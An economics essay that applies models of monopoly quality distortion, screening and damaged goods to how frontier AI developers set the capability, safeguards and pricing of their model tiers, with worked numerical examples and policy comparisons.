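# Monopoly Quality Distortion and the Frontier AI Developer: Do Models of Undersupplied Quality Explain How Capable and How Safe AI Is Made?

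## What the developer chooses and who knows what

Monopoly quality distortion is the gap between the quality that a seller with market power chooses and the quality that would bring the largest total benefit after costs. Economists worked out the main theory in the 1970s. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) models a monopolist that sets both the price and quality of its product. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) models one that sells versions of different quality to customers who care about quality to different degrees. In both models the monopolist generally chooses the wrong quality, often one that is too low.

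A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Like a monopolist, it decides how good its product will be, and it knows things about that product that customers and regulators do not. It is unclear whether the monopoly models fit such a company, mostly because the classic ones make different assumptions about who lacks information, and partly because some of the people an AI model harms never bought it.

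### Quality and its efficient level

Economists use "quality" to mean anything about a product that virtually every buyer would want more of if it cost nothing extra. *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing* (Amir, Gama and Maret, 2019) applies the idea to organic produce, since nearly all shoppers prefer the more environmentally friendly tomato when prices are equal. A car's fuel economy also fits the definition, but its color does not, because some people like red and others blue. Mussa and Rosen represent quality with a single number, q, which is larger for better varieties. Buyers in their model agree on the ranking and differ only in how much they will pay for one more unit of quality. Economists write this amount as θ and call it the buyer's type.

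The efficient level of quality maximizes total benefit minus total cost, where cost includes harm to outsiders. Suppose a product of quality q costs the seller q²/2 dollars to make, so that each further unit of quality costs more than the last, and a buyer will pay $10 per unit of quality. Raising q from 9 to 10 is worthwhile because it costs $9.50 and gives the buyer $10 of value, but raising it from 10 to 11 would cost $10.50 for the same $10 of value. The efficient level is therefore 10, where the marginal cost of quality equals θ, the buyer's willingness to pay per unit. In Mussa and Rosen's setting, a competitive market reaches this level without intervention.

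Now suppose that each unit of quality also does $2 of damage to people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. This damage is the external harm, h. The efficient level of quality drops to 8, but the buyer and seller still settle on 10 because they bear none of the damage. Quality is then two units too high, even without a monopoly. Mussa and Rosen compare their monopolist with competition, which is a sound benchmark when h is zero but misleading when h is large.

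Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of social welfare omits h, the term for damage, and they offer two defenses. Consumers may already care enough about the damage to pay less for dirtier goods, which they think might nearly hold in the Nordic countries but not commonly elsewhere. Or the damage may be small enough for nature to repair. Neither defense applies well to AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that lets someone create intimate images of a person without that person's consent. The victim is harmed but was not a party to the sale. The report classes this as a market failure because the developer's costs are lower than society's.

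### Market power

Haltom (2015), in *Market Power*, a short explainer for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, defines market power as the ability to raise prices above marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Haltom adds that economists are chiefly concerned with the sales lost when people who value a good at more than it costs to produce go without it, rather than with the transfer of money from buyers to sellers.

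In AI, a price above marginal cost is weak evidence of market power. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. A developer that charged only the cost of answering each query would never earn that back.

The OECD's *The evolving concept of market power in the digital economy* (2022), a background note for competition officials, defines market power as the ability to keep prices above, or quality below, a competitive level. Including quality makes the definition more relevant here, but it also assumes that a seller using market power can only make quality too low. In Spence's model, the seller can set quality too low or too high. It seems better to define market power by price, as the ability to keep prices above the competitive level without losing the business to rivals, and to leave its effect on quality open.

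### Capability and safety as separate choices

A frontier developer chooses at least two kinds of quality. Capability (q) is how much a model can do for its user. Safety (s) is how much the model and its safeguards reduce the chance or size of harm.

Anthropic sells capability and safety in different mixtures. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of one underlying model, so the developer chose q once and s separately for each version. Fable 5, for the general public, hands queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists these as certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a new model on another model's answers). Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, runs without some of those safeguards.

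The separation is not complete, because a stricter safeguard can also lower the capability a harmless user receives. A Fable user with an innocent question about network security, for example, may get the weaker model's answer. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Bengio and colleagues list the possible trade-off between stronger safeguards and usefulness among the difficulties policymakers face.

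Part of s may also fall outside what economists mean by quality. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the same price for both versions, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text). Anthropic runs an application process for the version with fewer safeguards and had recently expanded it, which suggests that a fair number of organizations want that version at the same price. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) listed safeguards, along with price and data retention, among the subjects of customer feedback that the company was trying to address.

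For buyers like these, safeguards against misuse are a nuisance that protects somebody else. But safety also includes reliability, and every buyer would rather have a coding agent that does not delete the wrong files. A theory about how sellers supply what buyers want will therefore apply much more easily to reliability than to misuse safeguards, which mainly outsiders want.

Having two dimensions also makes the mathematics harder. Mussa and Rosen, whose model has one, expected virtually all their results to hold if the customers who care most about one attribute also care most about the others, and they saw little reason to give up the general conclusion even where tastes diverge. Hermalin (2014) is more cautious. The survey *Uncertainty and imperfect information in markets* calls the extension to several dimensions difficult in general, because the theorist must describe how a buyer's willingness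 to trade one attribute for another changes with the buyer's type. This difficulty arises when a developer sells both to a security firm that values capability and dislikes safeguards and to a hospital that values both.

### Two meanings of "safety-critical"

In engineering, a safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people, and the quality that matters is reliability. Bengio and colleagues use the term this way when they contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. They note that computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances about AI. Safety-critical quality in this sense means safeguards and reliability, and is part of s.

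AI companies instead use the word "critical" for dangerous capabilities, which are skills, such as finding flaws in software, that are useful to buyers but can also harm others. These capabilities are part of q. In the company safety frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare, OpenAI reserves the label "Critical" for capabilities that could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm. Amazon sets "Critical Capability Thresholds" for abilities that could do the public significant harm if misused.

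Suppose a developer with market power supplies too little quality. This is worrying if the quality is reliability or safeguards, because the public gets a more hazardous product than it should. If the quality is skill at finding software flaws, it is reassuring that attackers get a weaker tool than they would in a competitive market, but so do the defenders who use Mythos to secure important software. The claim that developers "underprovide safety-critical quality" therefore has no clear meaning unless we know whether it refers to q or s.

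### Who lacks which fact

An information gap is a difference in what the developer, its customers and the regulator know, so it does not include ignorance they all share. Hermalin's example of shared ignorance is a farmer and a granary who agree on a futures contract when neither knows the coming season's weather.

Hermalin sorts true gaps in knowledge by which party knows more when the two sides bargain. The distinction matters because each case creates a different problem. When the buyer knows more, the seller has to leave the buyer some surplus in exchange for revealing that knowledge. The seller therefore cannot capture the whole gain from trade and lacks the proper incentive to maximize it. When the seller knows more, the seller cannot fully commit to not deceiving the buyer.

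In Mussa and Rosen's model, the seller knows how tastes for quality vary across the population but cannot tell before a sale how much a given customer values it. The seller therefore offers a menu of versions at different prices, lets customers sort themselves by choosing, and cuts quality for everyone except those who value it most. Buyers and seller both understand the product itself. An AI developer would be in the same position if it could not tell whether a new subscriber was a hobbyist or a bank that would pay fifty times as much.

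In Mussa and Rosen's model, the seller doesn't know how much each buyer values quality. People worry about the reverse with AI, where the developer knows more about the risks than others do. The model therefore doesn't show that secrecy about risk leads to unsafe products.

Spence's regulator lacks a different fact, which is what the average buyer would pay for quality. The regulator needs this average to find the efficient level of quality, and Spence calls finding it a difficult informational question. A product's price shows only what the product is worth to the marginal buyer, who is indifferent between buying and not buying, and not how much an improvement would be worth to all the customers who would have bought anyway.

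Customers in this model see quality perfectly. Amir and colleagues, who build on Spence, state this assumption in a footnote. They assume that consumers, the firm and the social planner all perceive quality correctly and similarly, and suggest that certified eco-labels might justify this. A regulator in the position Spence describes could read the result of every safety test and still not know how much safety to require.

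With AI, buyers and regulators do not know how safe the model is, and the developer knows more than they do. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal evaluations, and they keep much of this to themselves. Some of the ignorance is shared, as with the farmer and the granary, because developers cannot always predict how their own models will behave. The rest is information that the developer has and others lack, a situation that neither Spence nor Mussa and Rosen modeled. Here the developer is like Hermalin's informed sellers, such as the owner of a used car who knows how often it breaks down. An analysis should also treat buyers and regulators separately, because a regulator may be able to demand test results that no customer would read.

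These materials yield four views of how a developer's choice goes wrong. More than one can be true at once, because they do not all concern the same kind of quality.

- Market power keeps quality too low, because a developer that cannot tell keen customers from lukewarm ones sells the lukewarm ones a reduced product in order to charge the keen ones more.
- Marginal customers decide how much safety the developer supplies, so there is too little of it if they value safety less than the average customer does, and too much if they value it more.
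- Developers undersupply safety because buyers cannot see it and so will not pay extra for it.
- Developers push capability too far because people outside the sale bear part of the harm.

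## The case that market power keeps quality too low

Mussa and Rosen's argument is easiest to follow with only two customers.

### Two customers

Suppose a developer sells to a hobbyist who will pay $1 per unit of quality and a bank that will pay $2. As in the earlier example, a version of quality q costs q²/2 dollars to supply, so the efficient quality is 1 for the hobbyist and 2 for the bank.

If the developer could tell the two apart, it would charge the hobbyist $1 and the bank $4, the most that each will pay. Both would get the efficient quality, and the developer would keep all the gains from trade. Mussa and Rosen make the same point about any monopolist that can recognize its customers and charge each a different price. In their model, market power lowers quality only if the seller also cannot tell which customers value quality most.

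Now suppose the developer cannot tell the customers apart. The bank could buy the hobbyist's version for $1 and get $2 of value from it, a surplus of $1. To sell the bank the better version, the developer has to leave it at least that much surplus, so it cuts the bank's price from $4 to $3. The $1 the bank keeps is its information rent, the surplus it gets because the developer does not know its type.

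The developer can win back some of this rent by making the hobbyist's version worse. If it cuts that version's quality from 1 to 0.9, the hobbyist's price drops to $0.90 and the cost drops from $0.50 to $0.405, so the developer's profit from the hobbyist falls by half a cent. But the bank would now gain only $0.90 by switching to the hobbyist's version, so the developer can charge it $3.10, ten cents more than before.

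A small cut in the quality of the hobbyists' version from the efficient level always raises profit, because it saves almost as much in cost as it loses in revenue from hobbyists. The size of the cut depends on the ratio of hobbyists to banks. With four hobbyists for every bank, the developer would cut the quality to 0.75. With equal numbers, it would stop serving hobbyists.

### The general rule

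When there are many types of buyer, the seller offers a menu that pairs each quality q with a price t. A buyer of type θ who chooses the pair (q, t) gets a payoff of θq − t. The seller intends the pair (q(θ), t(θ)) for type θ. The menu must satisfy two constraints.

- Participation: θq(θ) − t(θ) ≥ 0, so that no buyer does better by staying away.
- Self-selection: θq(θ) − t(θ) ≥ θq(θ′) − t(θ′) for every other type θ′, so that no buyer prefers a version meant for somebody else.

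Self-selection means that a higher type can never get lower quality than a lower type. It also fixes how much surplus each buyer keeps. A buyer whose type is 0.01 above θ can always take the version meant for θ, and values it at 0.01 × q(θ) more than the buyer it was meant for. The seller has to leave the higher type that much extra. Adding up these steps from the lowest type served, θ*, gives the information rent of type θ:

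z(θ) = ∫ q(x) dx, from θ* to θ.

The lowest type served earns no rent, since the seller can raise all its prices until that buyer is indifferent between buying and not buying. Every other buyer's rent rises with the quality of the versions below their own, so the seller has an incentive to make those versions worse.

Let F(θ) be the share of buyers whose type is θ or lower, and let f(θ) be the density of buyers at θ, meaning roughly how many there are close to it. If the seller raises quality by one small unit for the buyers near θ, each of them will pay θ more, which brings in θf(θ). But the rent of every buyer above them goes up by the same unit, and there are 1 − F(θ) of those buyers. The net gain in revenue is θf(θ) − (1 − F(θ)). Dividing by f(θ) gives the gain per buyer served:

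virtual value = θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ).

Mussa and Rosen call this amount marginal revenue, and it plays the same role as marginal revenue in ordinary monopoly theory. The seller raises quality for type θ until the marginal cost of quality equals the virtual value. An efficient seller would continue until marginal cost equaled θ, and the quality distortion is the difference between the two resulting quality levels.

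The buyer with the highest type gets the efficient quality, because no one has a higher type, so 1 − F is zero and virtual value equals θ. Every other buyer gets less than the efficient quality.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical, not taken from Mussa and Rosen's paper, though they fit a case the paper solves. Suppose buyers' types are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and a version of quality q again costs q²/2. Then f is 1 and 1 − F is 2 − θ, so virtual value is θ − (2 − θ), or 2θ − 2. Marginal cost is q, so the monopolist supplies quality 2θ − 2, while the efficient level is θ.

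| Buyer's type | Efficient quality | Monopolist's quality | Price under competition | Monopolist's price | Buyer's surplus under competition | Buyer's surplus under monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $0.50 | none | $0.50 | $0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | $1.125 | $1.25 | $1.125 | $0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | $2 | $3 | $2 | $1 |

The middle buyer pays more than under competition for a worse product. The top buyer gets the same product as under competition but loses the most money. Mussa and Rosen prove that, in general, the loss of consumer surplus grows with θ and is largest for the customers whose quality does not fall.

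Total surplus averages 1 per buyer under monopoly and 7/6 when quality is efficient. Under monopoly, the seller earns 2/3 in profit and buyers keep 1/3. The distortion reduces surplus by 1/6, a seventh of what the market could produce. Compared with competition, buyers lose much more than 1/6, but most of their loss is a transfer to the seller.

The monopolist also sells a wider range of versions. A competitive market would offer qualities from 1 to 2, while the monopolist extends the range down almost to 0. Half of all buyers get a product worse than the worst one a competitive market would offer. Offering many plans is therefore no evidence that a seller serves its poorer customers well.

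### Exclusion and bunching

In the example, only the very lowest type gets nothing. If types ran from 0 to 2 instead, the formula for virtual value would still be 2θ − 2, which is negative for everyone below 1. The monopolist would turn away half the market, although all of these buyers except the very lowest type would pay something for quality and would be served in a competitive market. It would turn them away because it would gain less from serving them than it would give up in rent to higher types.

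The rule needs an adjustment when virtual value falls as θ rises, which happens where the density of buyers drops suddenly. Suppose many buyers have types near 1.2, where the density is 2 and 40% of buyers have higher types. Virtual value there is 1.2 − 0.4/2, or 1.0. At 1.3 the density is only 0.5 and 30% of buyers have higher types, so virtual value is 1.3 − 0.3/0.5, or 0.7. Following the rule would mean giving the keener buyer the worse version, which self-selection rules out. The seller instead sells one version to the whole group around these types, which economists call bunching, and chooses its quality so that marginal cost equals the group's average virtual value. Mussa and Rosen show that the monopolist never bunches its keenest customers.

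Bunching is one reason a company might sell only three plans. Mussa and Rosen point out that a fixed cost for each variety would also reduce the range to a few separate products.

### How general the result is

Mussa and Rosen assume that a buyer's value is θ times q. Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Monopoly with incomplete information*, allow far more varied preferences, as long as higher types always value an extra unit more. They also find that everyone except the highest type gets less than the efficient amount. Their main subject is quantity discounts, but they show that the same mathematics applies to quality if q stands for quality rather than quantity.

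They also consider buyers who choose both quality and quantity. Under suitable conditions, the seller bundles higher quality with larger quantity and gains nothing from a separate discount schedule for each quality. AI subscriptions often look like this, with more expensive plans including both a stronger model and a larger usage allowance.

Maskin and Riley note two limits of their model that matter for AI. The seller posts prices and never negotiates, whereas a large bank buying AI for all its staff may well negotiate. Buyers also differ in only one characteristic that the seller can't observe, and Maskin and Riley, like Hermalin, think this restriction is hard to relax.

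Srinagesh and Bradburd (1989), in *Quality Distortion by a Discriminating Monopolist*, trace the downward distortion in quality to the assumption that buyers who get more total value from quality also value each extra unit more. Without that assumption, they find, the seller may raise quality above the efficient level so that different types of buyers choose different versions of the product.

Suppose a call center values having any model at $6, plus $1 per unit of capability, and a research lab values having one at $3, plus $2 per unit. If supplying a model with capability q costs $q²/2, the efficient levels are 1 for the call center and 2 for the lab. But if the developer sells the lab a capability of 2 for $7, the call center would gain $1 by buying that version, so the developer can charge the call center only $6 for its own. If the developer gives the lab a capability of 3 and charges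 $9, the call center gains nothing by switching and will pay $7 for its own version. The developer earns 50 cents less from the lab and $1 more from the call center. It therefore profits from giving the lab more capability than is efficient, because this keeps the call center from preferring the lab's version.

de Meza (1997), in *Product diversity under monopoly*, reaches a similar exception for the top of the product line. After a mild relaxation of Mussa and Rosen's assumption about preferences, a monopolist's range may include higher qualities than a competitive industry would sell. This exception is important for frontier AI, where much of the concern is about the most capable model and not the budget versions. Mussa and Rosen's own result gives no reason to expect market power to hold back the best model on sale, and de Meza's suggests that it could even push that model further.

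### Quality as capability

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) applies the same framework to a monopoly that sells access to a language model. Quality can mean a more capable model, more reasoning effort on each answer or a larger usage allowance, and each further unit takes more computing power than the last. Types θ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so virtual value is 2θ − 1 and the lower half of the market gets nothing when subscriptions are the only source of revenue.

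Companies do give free users a working chatbot, which seems to contradict this prediction. Ji and colleagues offer advertising as an explanation. If better answers make the advertisements next to them more valuable, the developer has a reason to serve people whose virtual value is negative. Suppose a full load of advertising halves the value of the service to the user, and each unit of quality brings in 0.2 of extra advertising revenue. In their model, the cutoff for useful service would then fall from 0.5 to 0.3.

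Advertising reduces exclusion at the bottom of the market but deepens the quality distortion for customers in the middle. When a seller offers some plans with advertising and others without, the middle plans are worse than they would be under subscriptions alone. Premium customers then have a weaker alternative, so they pay more for an unchanged product.

One objection is that AI customers differ in far more than one way. Some value help with code but have no use for translation, for example. In *The Economics of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) study buyers who differ in how much they value accurate work and in how many tasks they have. They find that, for any given number of tasks, the seller's problem is analogous to Mussa and Rosen's. The formula for virtual value is the same, and the seller again excludes buyers whose virtual value is zero or negative.

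A later version, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), shows that under certain assumptions about how computing power turns into useful output, a single number summarizes a user's values across all tasks. The seller's best menu is then a set of contracts in which buyers commit to a budget and spend it on different kinds of tokens. The authors find counterparts to their theory in the pricing of Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub.

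Tiered plans alone do not show that any customer gets too little capability, because Mussa and Rosen's competitive market also sells different qualities at different prices. Stronger evidence of distortion would be a customer who would pay more for an upgrade than it costs to supply, but is not offered it at a price they would accept. In the worked example, the buyer of type 1.5 gets a quality of 1 and would pay $1.50 per unit for slightly more quality, which would cost the seller only about $1 per unit. To find such customers in AI, an economist would need the developer's costs as well as its prices. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the available price data how quickly costs rise with quality.

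In the economic model, higher quality costs more per customer. This assumption fits some kinds of capability better than others. Longer reasoning and higher usage limits take more computing power for each customer, but the developer pays for training once, however many people use the result.

Mussa and Rosen's prediction for the top of the market also fits the evidence poorly. Their seller gives its best version to whoever will pay most for it, but *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes developers restricting access to models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, that rank above the ones they sell generally. A customer outside the approved group could not get access just by offering more money. Concern about misuse or a wish to keep the best model away from competitors could explain this policy, but Mussa and Rosen's kind of price discrimination does not.

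None of this shows that society would gain from giving everyone more capability, because the efficient level of capability is lower when it also harms third parties.

### Quality as safety

Mussa and Rosen's mathematics does not depend on what q stands for, so q can also be safety. In the worked example, the customers who will pay most for safety would get a level of 2, while those who will pay least would get 0 instead of the efficient 1. The developer would leave protection out of its cheaper versions, even where their users would pay what it cost, because a safe cheap version would draw customers away from the expensive one. A minimum safety standard would then mainly affect the cheaper versions.

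For this to happen, the developer must be able to sell safety separately to each buyer, and buyers must be able to see how much they are getting. The customers who will pay most for the product as a whole must also be the ones who care most about safety. The hospital in the earlier example may fit that description, but the security firm does not.

Some safety features do meet these conditions. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that limits or turns off features connecting ChatGPT to the web and other services. The setting is for people who handle sensitive information and will give up some usefulness for stricter protection. A customer can see whether web access is off, and OpenAI can switch the setting on for one account without affecting another.

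OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for enterprise plans in February 2026, which fits the model, but in June it began extending the setting to personal accounts. A seller using safety to separate its customers would have had a reason to keep the setting off personal accounts. The four-month delay seems at least as consistent with OpenAI testing a new feature on business customers first.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) is a more ambiguous case. It announces a package, developed with more than 100 customers in industries such as finance and healthcare, that detects misuse while storing data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. The package partly benefits the buyer, since misuse sometimes involves criminals stealing a business customer's credentials. But much of the appeal is probably privacy, and detecting attacks on other people protects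 them whether or not they are customers. The package shows that developers design safeguards with business buyers in mind, but not that they make the ordinary version less safe in order to sell the package.

Other kinds of safety are much harder to see. A bank choosing between two versions cannot easily tell that one makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 tasks and the other once in 20,000. If it cannot tell, it has no reason to pay extra for the safer one, and the developer cannot use safety to sort its customers by how much they will pay.

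Safety is also difficult to sell separately when it is part of the underlying model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The analysis covers everyday failures, such as bad legal advice about a canceled booking, but not catastrophic risks. Each agency can train the chatbot further on its own data, which makes only its own version safer, while the developer's safety training benefits every agency.

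Tsoy finds that the developer may invest too little in this shared training, because the fees it negotiates do not capture all the benefit to its customers. Underinvestment also leaves safety too low, but for a different reason than in Mussa and Rosen's model. Tsoy's developer has no cheap version whose quality it could hold down, and when it invests too little, all its customers, including the best ones, get a less safe model.

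## When one costly model is sold in full and reduced versions

Mussa and Rosen's seller pays for the quality of each unit it produces, whereas an AI developer pays to train a model once. The developer can copy the trained model for any number of customers and cheaply make weaker versions by switching off features or limiting what a copy will do.

*Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) rebuilds the theory on the assumption that cost depends only on the best quality the seller develops, and that copying and degrading the product are free. One of its examples is a word processor whose basic subscribers run the same code as premium subscribers, with some functions turned off.

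The new assumption changes the efficient plan. In Mussa and Rosen's model, a hobbyist should get a worse version than a bank, because the extra quality would cost more than it is worth to the hobbyist. But if the bank's version already exists and copies are free, the hobbyist would benefit from a copy at no extra cost, so the efficient plan gives everyone the best version. The developer should improve that version until the cost of a further unit of quality equals all buyers' combined gain from it.

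A monopolist departs from this plan by developing a best version that is too weak and selling some buyers degraded copies of it. In Mussa and Rosen's model, the customer who values quality most gets the efficient quality, but here even that customer gets too little. This gives a reason, missing from the earlier model, to expect market power to reduce the capability of the best AI model on sale.

### A worked example

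Dall'Ara and Sartori illustrate their results with a case simple enough to solve by hand. The dollar amounts and number of buyers below are hypothetical.

Suppose a million buyers have types spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a buyer of type θ will pay √q + θq dollars for a model of quality q. The first term is the value everyone gets from basic uses, and it grows more slowly as q rises. The second term is larger for keener buyers and matters more at high quality. Developing a model of quality q has a one-time cost of q²/2 million dollars.

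A further unit of quality is worth 1/(2√q) + θ to a buyer of type θ, and the average type is 1/2. The efficient quality therefore solves

1/(2√q) + 1/2 = q,

which gives q = 1. Everyone should get this version. Buyers would value it at $1.5 million in total and it would cost $0.5 million to develop, so total surplus would be $1 million.

The monopolist cannot tell buyers apart, so it acts on virtual value, which here is 2θ − 1, instead of θ. Suppose for the moment that it has already developed a best version of quality Q. Giving a buyer more quality, up to Q, costs it nothing, so it keeps going until the extra revenue is zero:

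1/(2√q) + 2θ − 1 = 0, or q = 1/(4(1 − 2θ)²).

Type 0 gets a quality of 0.25 and type 0.1 gets 0.39. Quality reaches Q at the cutoff type b = 1/2 − 1/(4√Q), and everyone above the cutoff gets the best version.

The seller also has to choose Q. If it raises Q slightly, the weaker versions and their prices stay the same. The only new revenue comes from the buyers above the cutoff, who make up a share 1 − b of the market. The price of the best version can rise only by what the improvement is worth to the least keen of them, which is b + 1/(2√Q). Marginal revenue is the product of these two amounts. Substituting for b shows that both equal 1/2 + 1/(4√Q), so the seller stops where

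(1/2 + 1/(4√Q))² = Q.

Taking square roots leaves a quadratic equation in √Q, whose solution is √Q = (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The best version therefore has a quality of about 0.65, and the cutoff type is about 0.19. The least keen buyer pays 50 cents for a quality of 0.25, and the best version sells for 86 cents.

The seller stops short of a quality of 1 because it cannot charge buyers for everything they gain. At that level, another unit of quality would be worth $1 to the average buyer but would bring in only about 56 cents of revenue per buyer in the market.

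Total surplus is about $0.88 million. Giving everyone the 0.65 version would raise it to $0.92 million at no extra cost, recovering $0.04 million of the loss. The other $0.08 million is lost because the best version is too weak.

In this model, a larger market leads to a better top version, because development costs the same however many people buy, but it also means a larger share of buyers get a weaker version. If the development cost were 3/32 as large relative to the market, the quality of the best version would rise to 4.1 (the efficient level would be 7.3), and the share of buyers getting a weaker one would rise from 19% to 38%.

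### Why a seller degrades its own product

Economists studied this practice long before language models. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, argued that manufacturers may deliberately damage part of their output to charge different customers different prices. The University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), a short piece by a lecturer in industrial organization, retells one case. In 1990 IBM introduced a cheaper laser printer that ran at half the speed of its existing one. *PC Magazine* found the two printers were identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the cheaper one down. Hahn, an economist at Keele University, gives the example of Intel's 486SX processor, which was a 486DX with its math coprocessor disabled.

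Deneckere and McAfee showed that selling a deliberately damaged version of a product alongside the full one can leave everyone better off. Suppose a developer has already trained a model that costs nothing to copy. A company would pay $10 for the full model and $5 for a reduced one, while a hobbyist would pay $4 and $3. If the developer sold only the full model, it would charge $10 and ignore the hobbyist, since charging $4 to both would bring in only $8. If it also sold a reduced version at $3, it would have to cut the full model's price to $8 to keep the company from switching. Revenue would rise from $10 to $11, the company would save $2, and the hobbyist would be no worse off, paying what the reduced version is worth to them.

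The reduced version is profitable here because it is worth half as much as the full model to the company but three quarters as much to the hobbyist. McAfee (2007) gives the general condition in *Pricing Damaged Goods*. When copies are free, adding a reduced version is profitable if it keeps a smaller share of the full product's value for the buyers who value that product more. If the reduced version were worth three quarters of the full one to both buyers, the company would value it at $7.50. The developer could then charge only $5.50 for the full model, and would earn more by selling that model alone.

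Dall'Ara and Sartori reach the same conclusion for Mussa and Rosen's preferences, in which a buyer's value is θ times q. When copies cost nothing to make, the seller offers one version at one price and turns away every buyer whose virtual value is negative. Offering several versions makes sense only if buyers differ more in how much they value advanced uses than in how much they value basic ones. That seems plausible for AI, since almost any subscriber can use help with an email, while few have a large software project to hand over.

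Dall'Ara and Sartori add to this older work the decision about how good to make the best version. In an earlier version of their paper, *Competitive Provision of Digital Goods*, Sartori (2018) points out that Deneckere and McAfee took the two quality levels as given, so their model could not show whether the better one was good enough.

### Banning reduced versions

A regulator might respond by banning degraded versions, which would force the seller to offer one version at one price. Dall'Ara and Sartori prove that, if the monopolist would otherwise have degraded some copies, the ban lowers the quality of the best version even further, but more buyers get it.

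In the worked example, the seller would serve everyone at √Q, the highest price the least keen buyer will pay. It would raise Q until 1/(2√Q) = Q, which gives a quality of 0.63 and a price of 79 cents. The best version is slightly worse than before, but the quality the least keen buyer gets more than doubles. Total surplus rises to $0.91 million. Every buyer gains except the least keen, who breaks even, and the seller's profit falls by about 1%.

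The ban can also backfire, because the seller may stop serving low types instead of improving what they get. In the example, the seller starts to do this once the development cost falls below half its original level. At 3/32 of the original level, the seller would offer a single version of quality 4 and price out a quarter of the market. Total surplus would be $2.63 million, compared with $2.69 million without the ban. A ban is therefore riskier when the market is large relative to the development cost, as it may be for a popular AI model.

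Ji and colleagues find a similar problem with limits on advertising in their model of a chatbot monopoly. In one numerical case, consumer surplus is 0.032 when the platform can show as many ads as it likes and 0.042 when a regulator bans ads. Consumer surplus is highest, at 0.049, when the regulator caps advertising at 78% of the maximum. A moderate cap makes the cheaper plans more useful, but a complete ban removes the revenue that pays for serving some low-value users.

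### Competition between developers

Competition can weaken the best version further. In Dall'Ara and Sartori's model, several firms simultaneously choose how good a product to develop and pay to develop it. They then see what their rivals have built and set prices. Buyers regard versions of the same quality from different firms as identical, so if two firms can supply a given quality, they undercut each other until its price is zero. The leader can charge only for quality beyond what the second-best firm can supply, and every other firm loses what it spent on development.

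In one possible outcome, a single firm invests and the rest stay out, which reproduces the monopoly. In the other outcomes, two or more firms invest, and each chooses its quality at random, never above the monopolist's level. These firms make no profit on average. The table applies these results to the worked example, with averages for the case of two active firms.

| | Best version | Least keen buyer's version | Total surplus ($ million) | Buyers' surplus ($ million) |
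|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient plan | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | depends on prices |
| Monopoly | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Monopoly with a ban on reduced versions | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Two active firms | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

With two active firms, buyers do far better than under monopoly, because the second firm's best version (quality 0.29 on average) is free and pushes down the price of anything better. But total surplus is lower. The second firm spends about $0.05 million developing its product, which Sartori counts as waste because the leader could supply the same quality at no extra cost.

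Dall'Ara and Sartori show that two firms can do better than one if development costs roughly the same whatever quality a firm aims for. Monopoly does better if the monopolist would have sold everyone the same version.

This result is probably a weak guide to how rivalry affects frontier AI. It holds only if a firm that falls slightly behind earns nothing, but a customer may well prefer the second-ranked model for a particular job. It also requires copies to be free. A developer that pays for computing power every time its model answers a question cannot let competition push the price to zero unless it has other revenue, such as advertising.

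### When running the model is expensive

Each use of a model costs the provider money, and some of the model's quality comes from that spending. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) studies a provider that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning for each answer. More reasoning can make the answer more accurate, but it costs more and takes longer. A user with an easy question may not want the maximum even if it were sold at cost.

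Bergemann and colleagues assume that all costs arise at this stage. They treat training as finished, so the developer decides only how to sell the model it has. The cost per token is constant for each of input, output and fine-tuning (adjusting the model on a customer's own data). Each further token improves the result less than the one before, so each increase in quality costs more than the last, as in Mussa and Rosen's model.

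In their worked example, where the developer sells packages of tokens, it turns away five ninths of potential buyers. A third buy only the base model, and the keenest ninth also pay for fine-tuning. The developer can do this by charging an upfront fee and a price per token. A buyer in the middle of the range of types pays a fee of 0.08 and twice the processing cost of each token, while the keenest buyer pays a fee of 0.71 and gets tokens at cost.

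Ji and colleagues also assume that each user's quality has its own cost, and they take the maximum quality as given. In an extension of their model, better answers eventually make advertising so valuable that every plan reaches that maximum. The plans then merge, because nobody would pay more for the same service. Everyone gets the best version, as in Dall'Ara and Sartori's efficient plan, but also sees as much advertising as the platform can show.

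Neither of these pricing models can show whether a monopolist trains too weak an AI model, because neither lets the developer choose how much to spend on training. Dall'Ara and Sartori's main model includes that choice but leaves out running costs. When they include both costs in an appendix, the efficient plan does not necessarily give everyone the best version.

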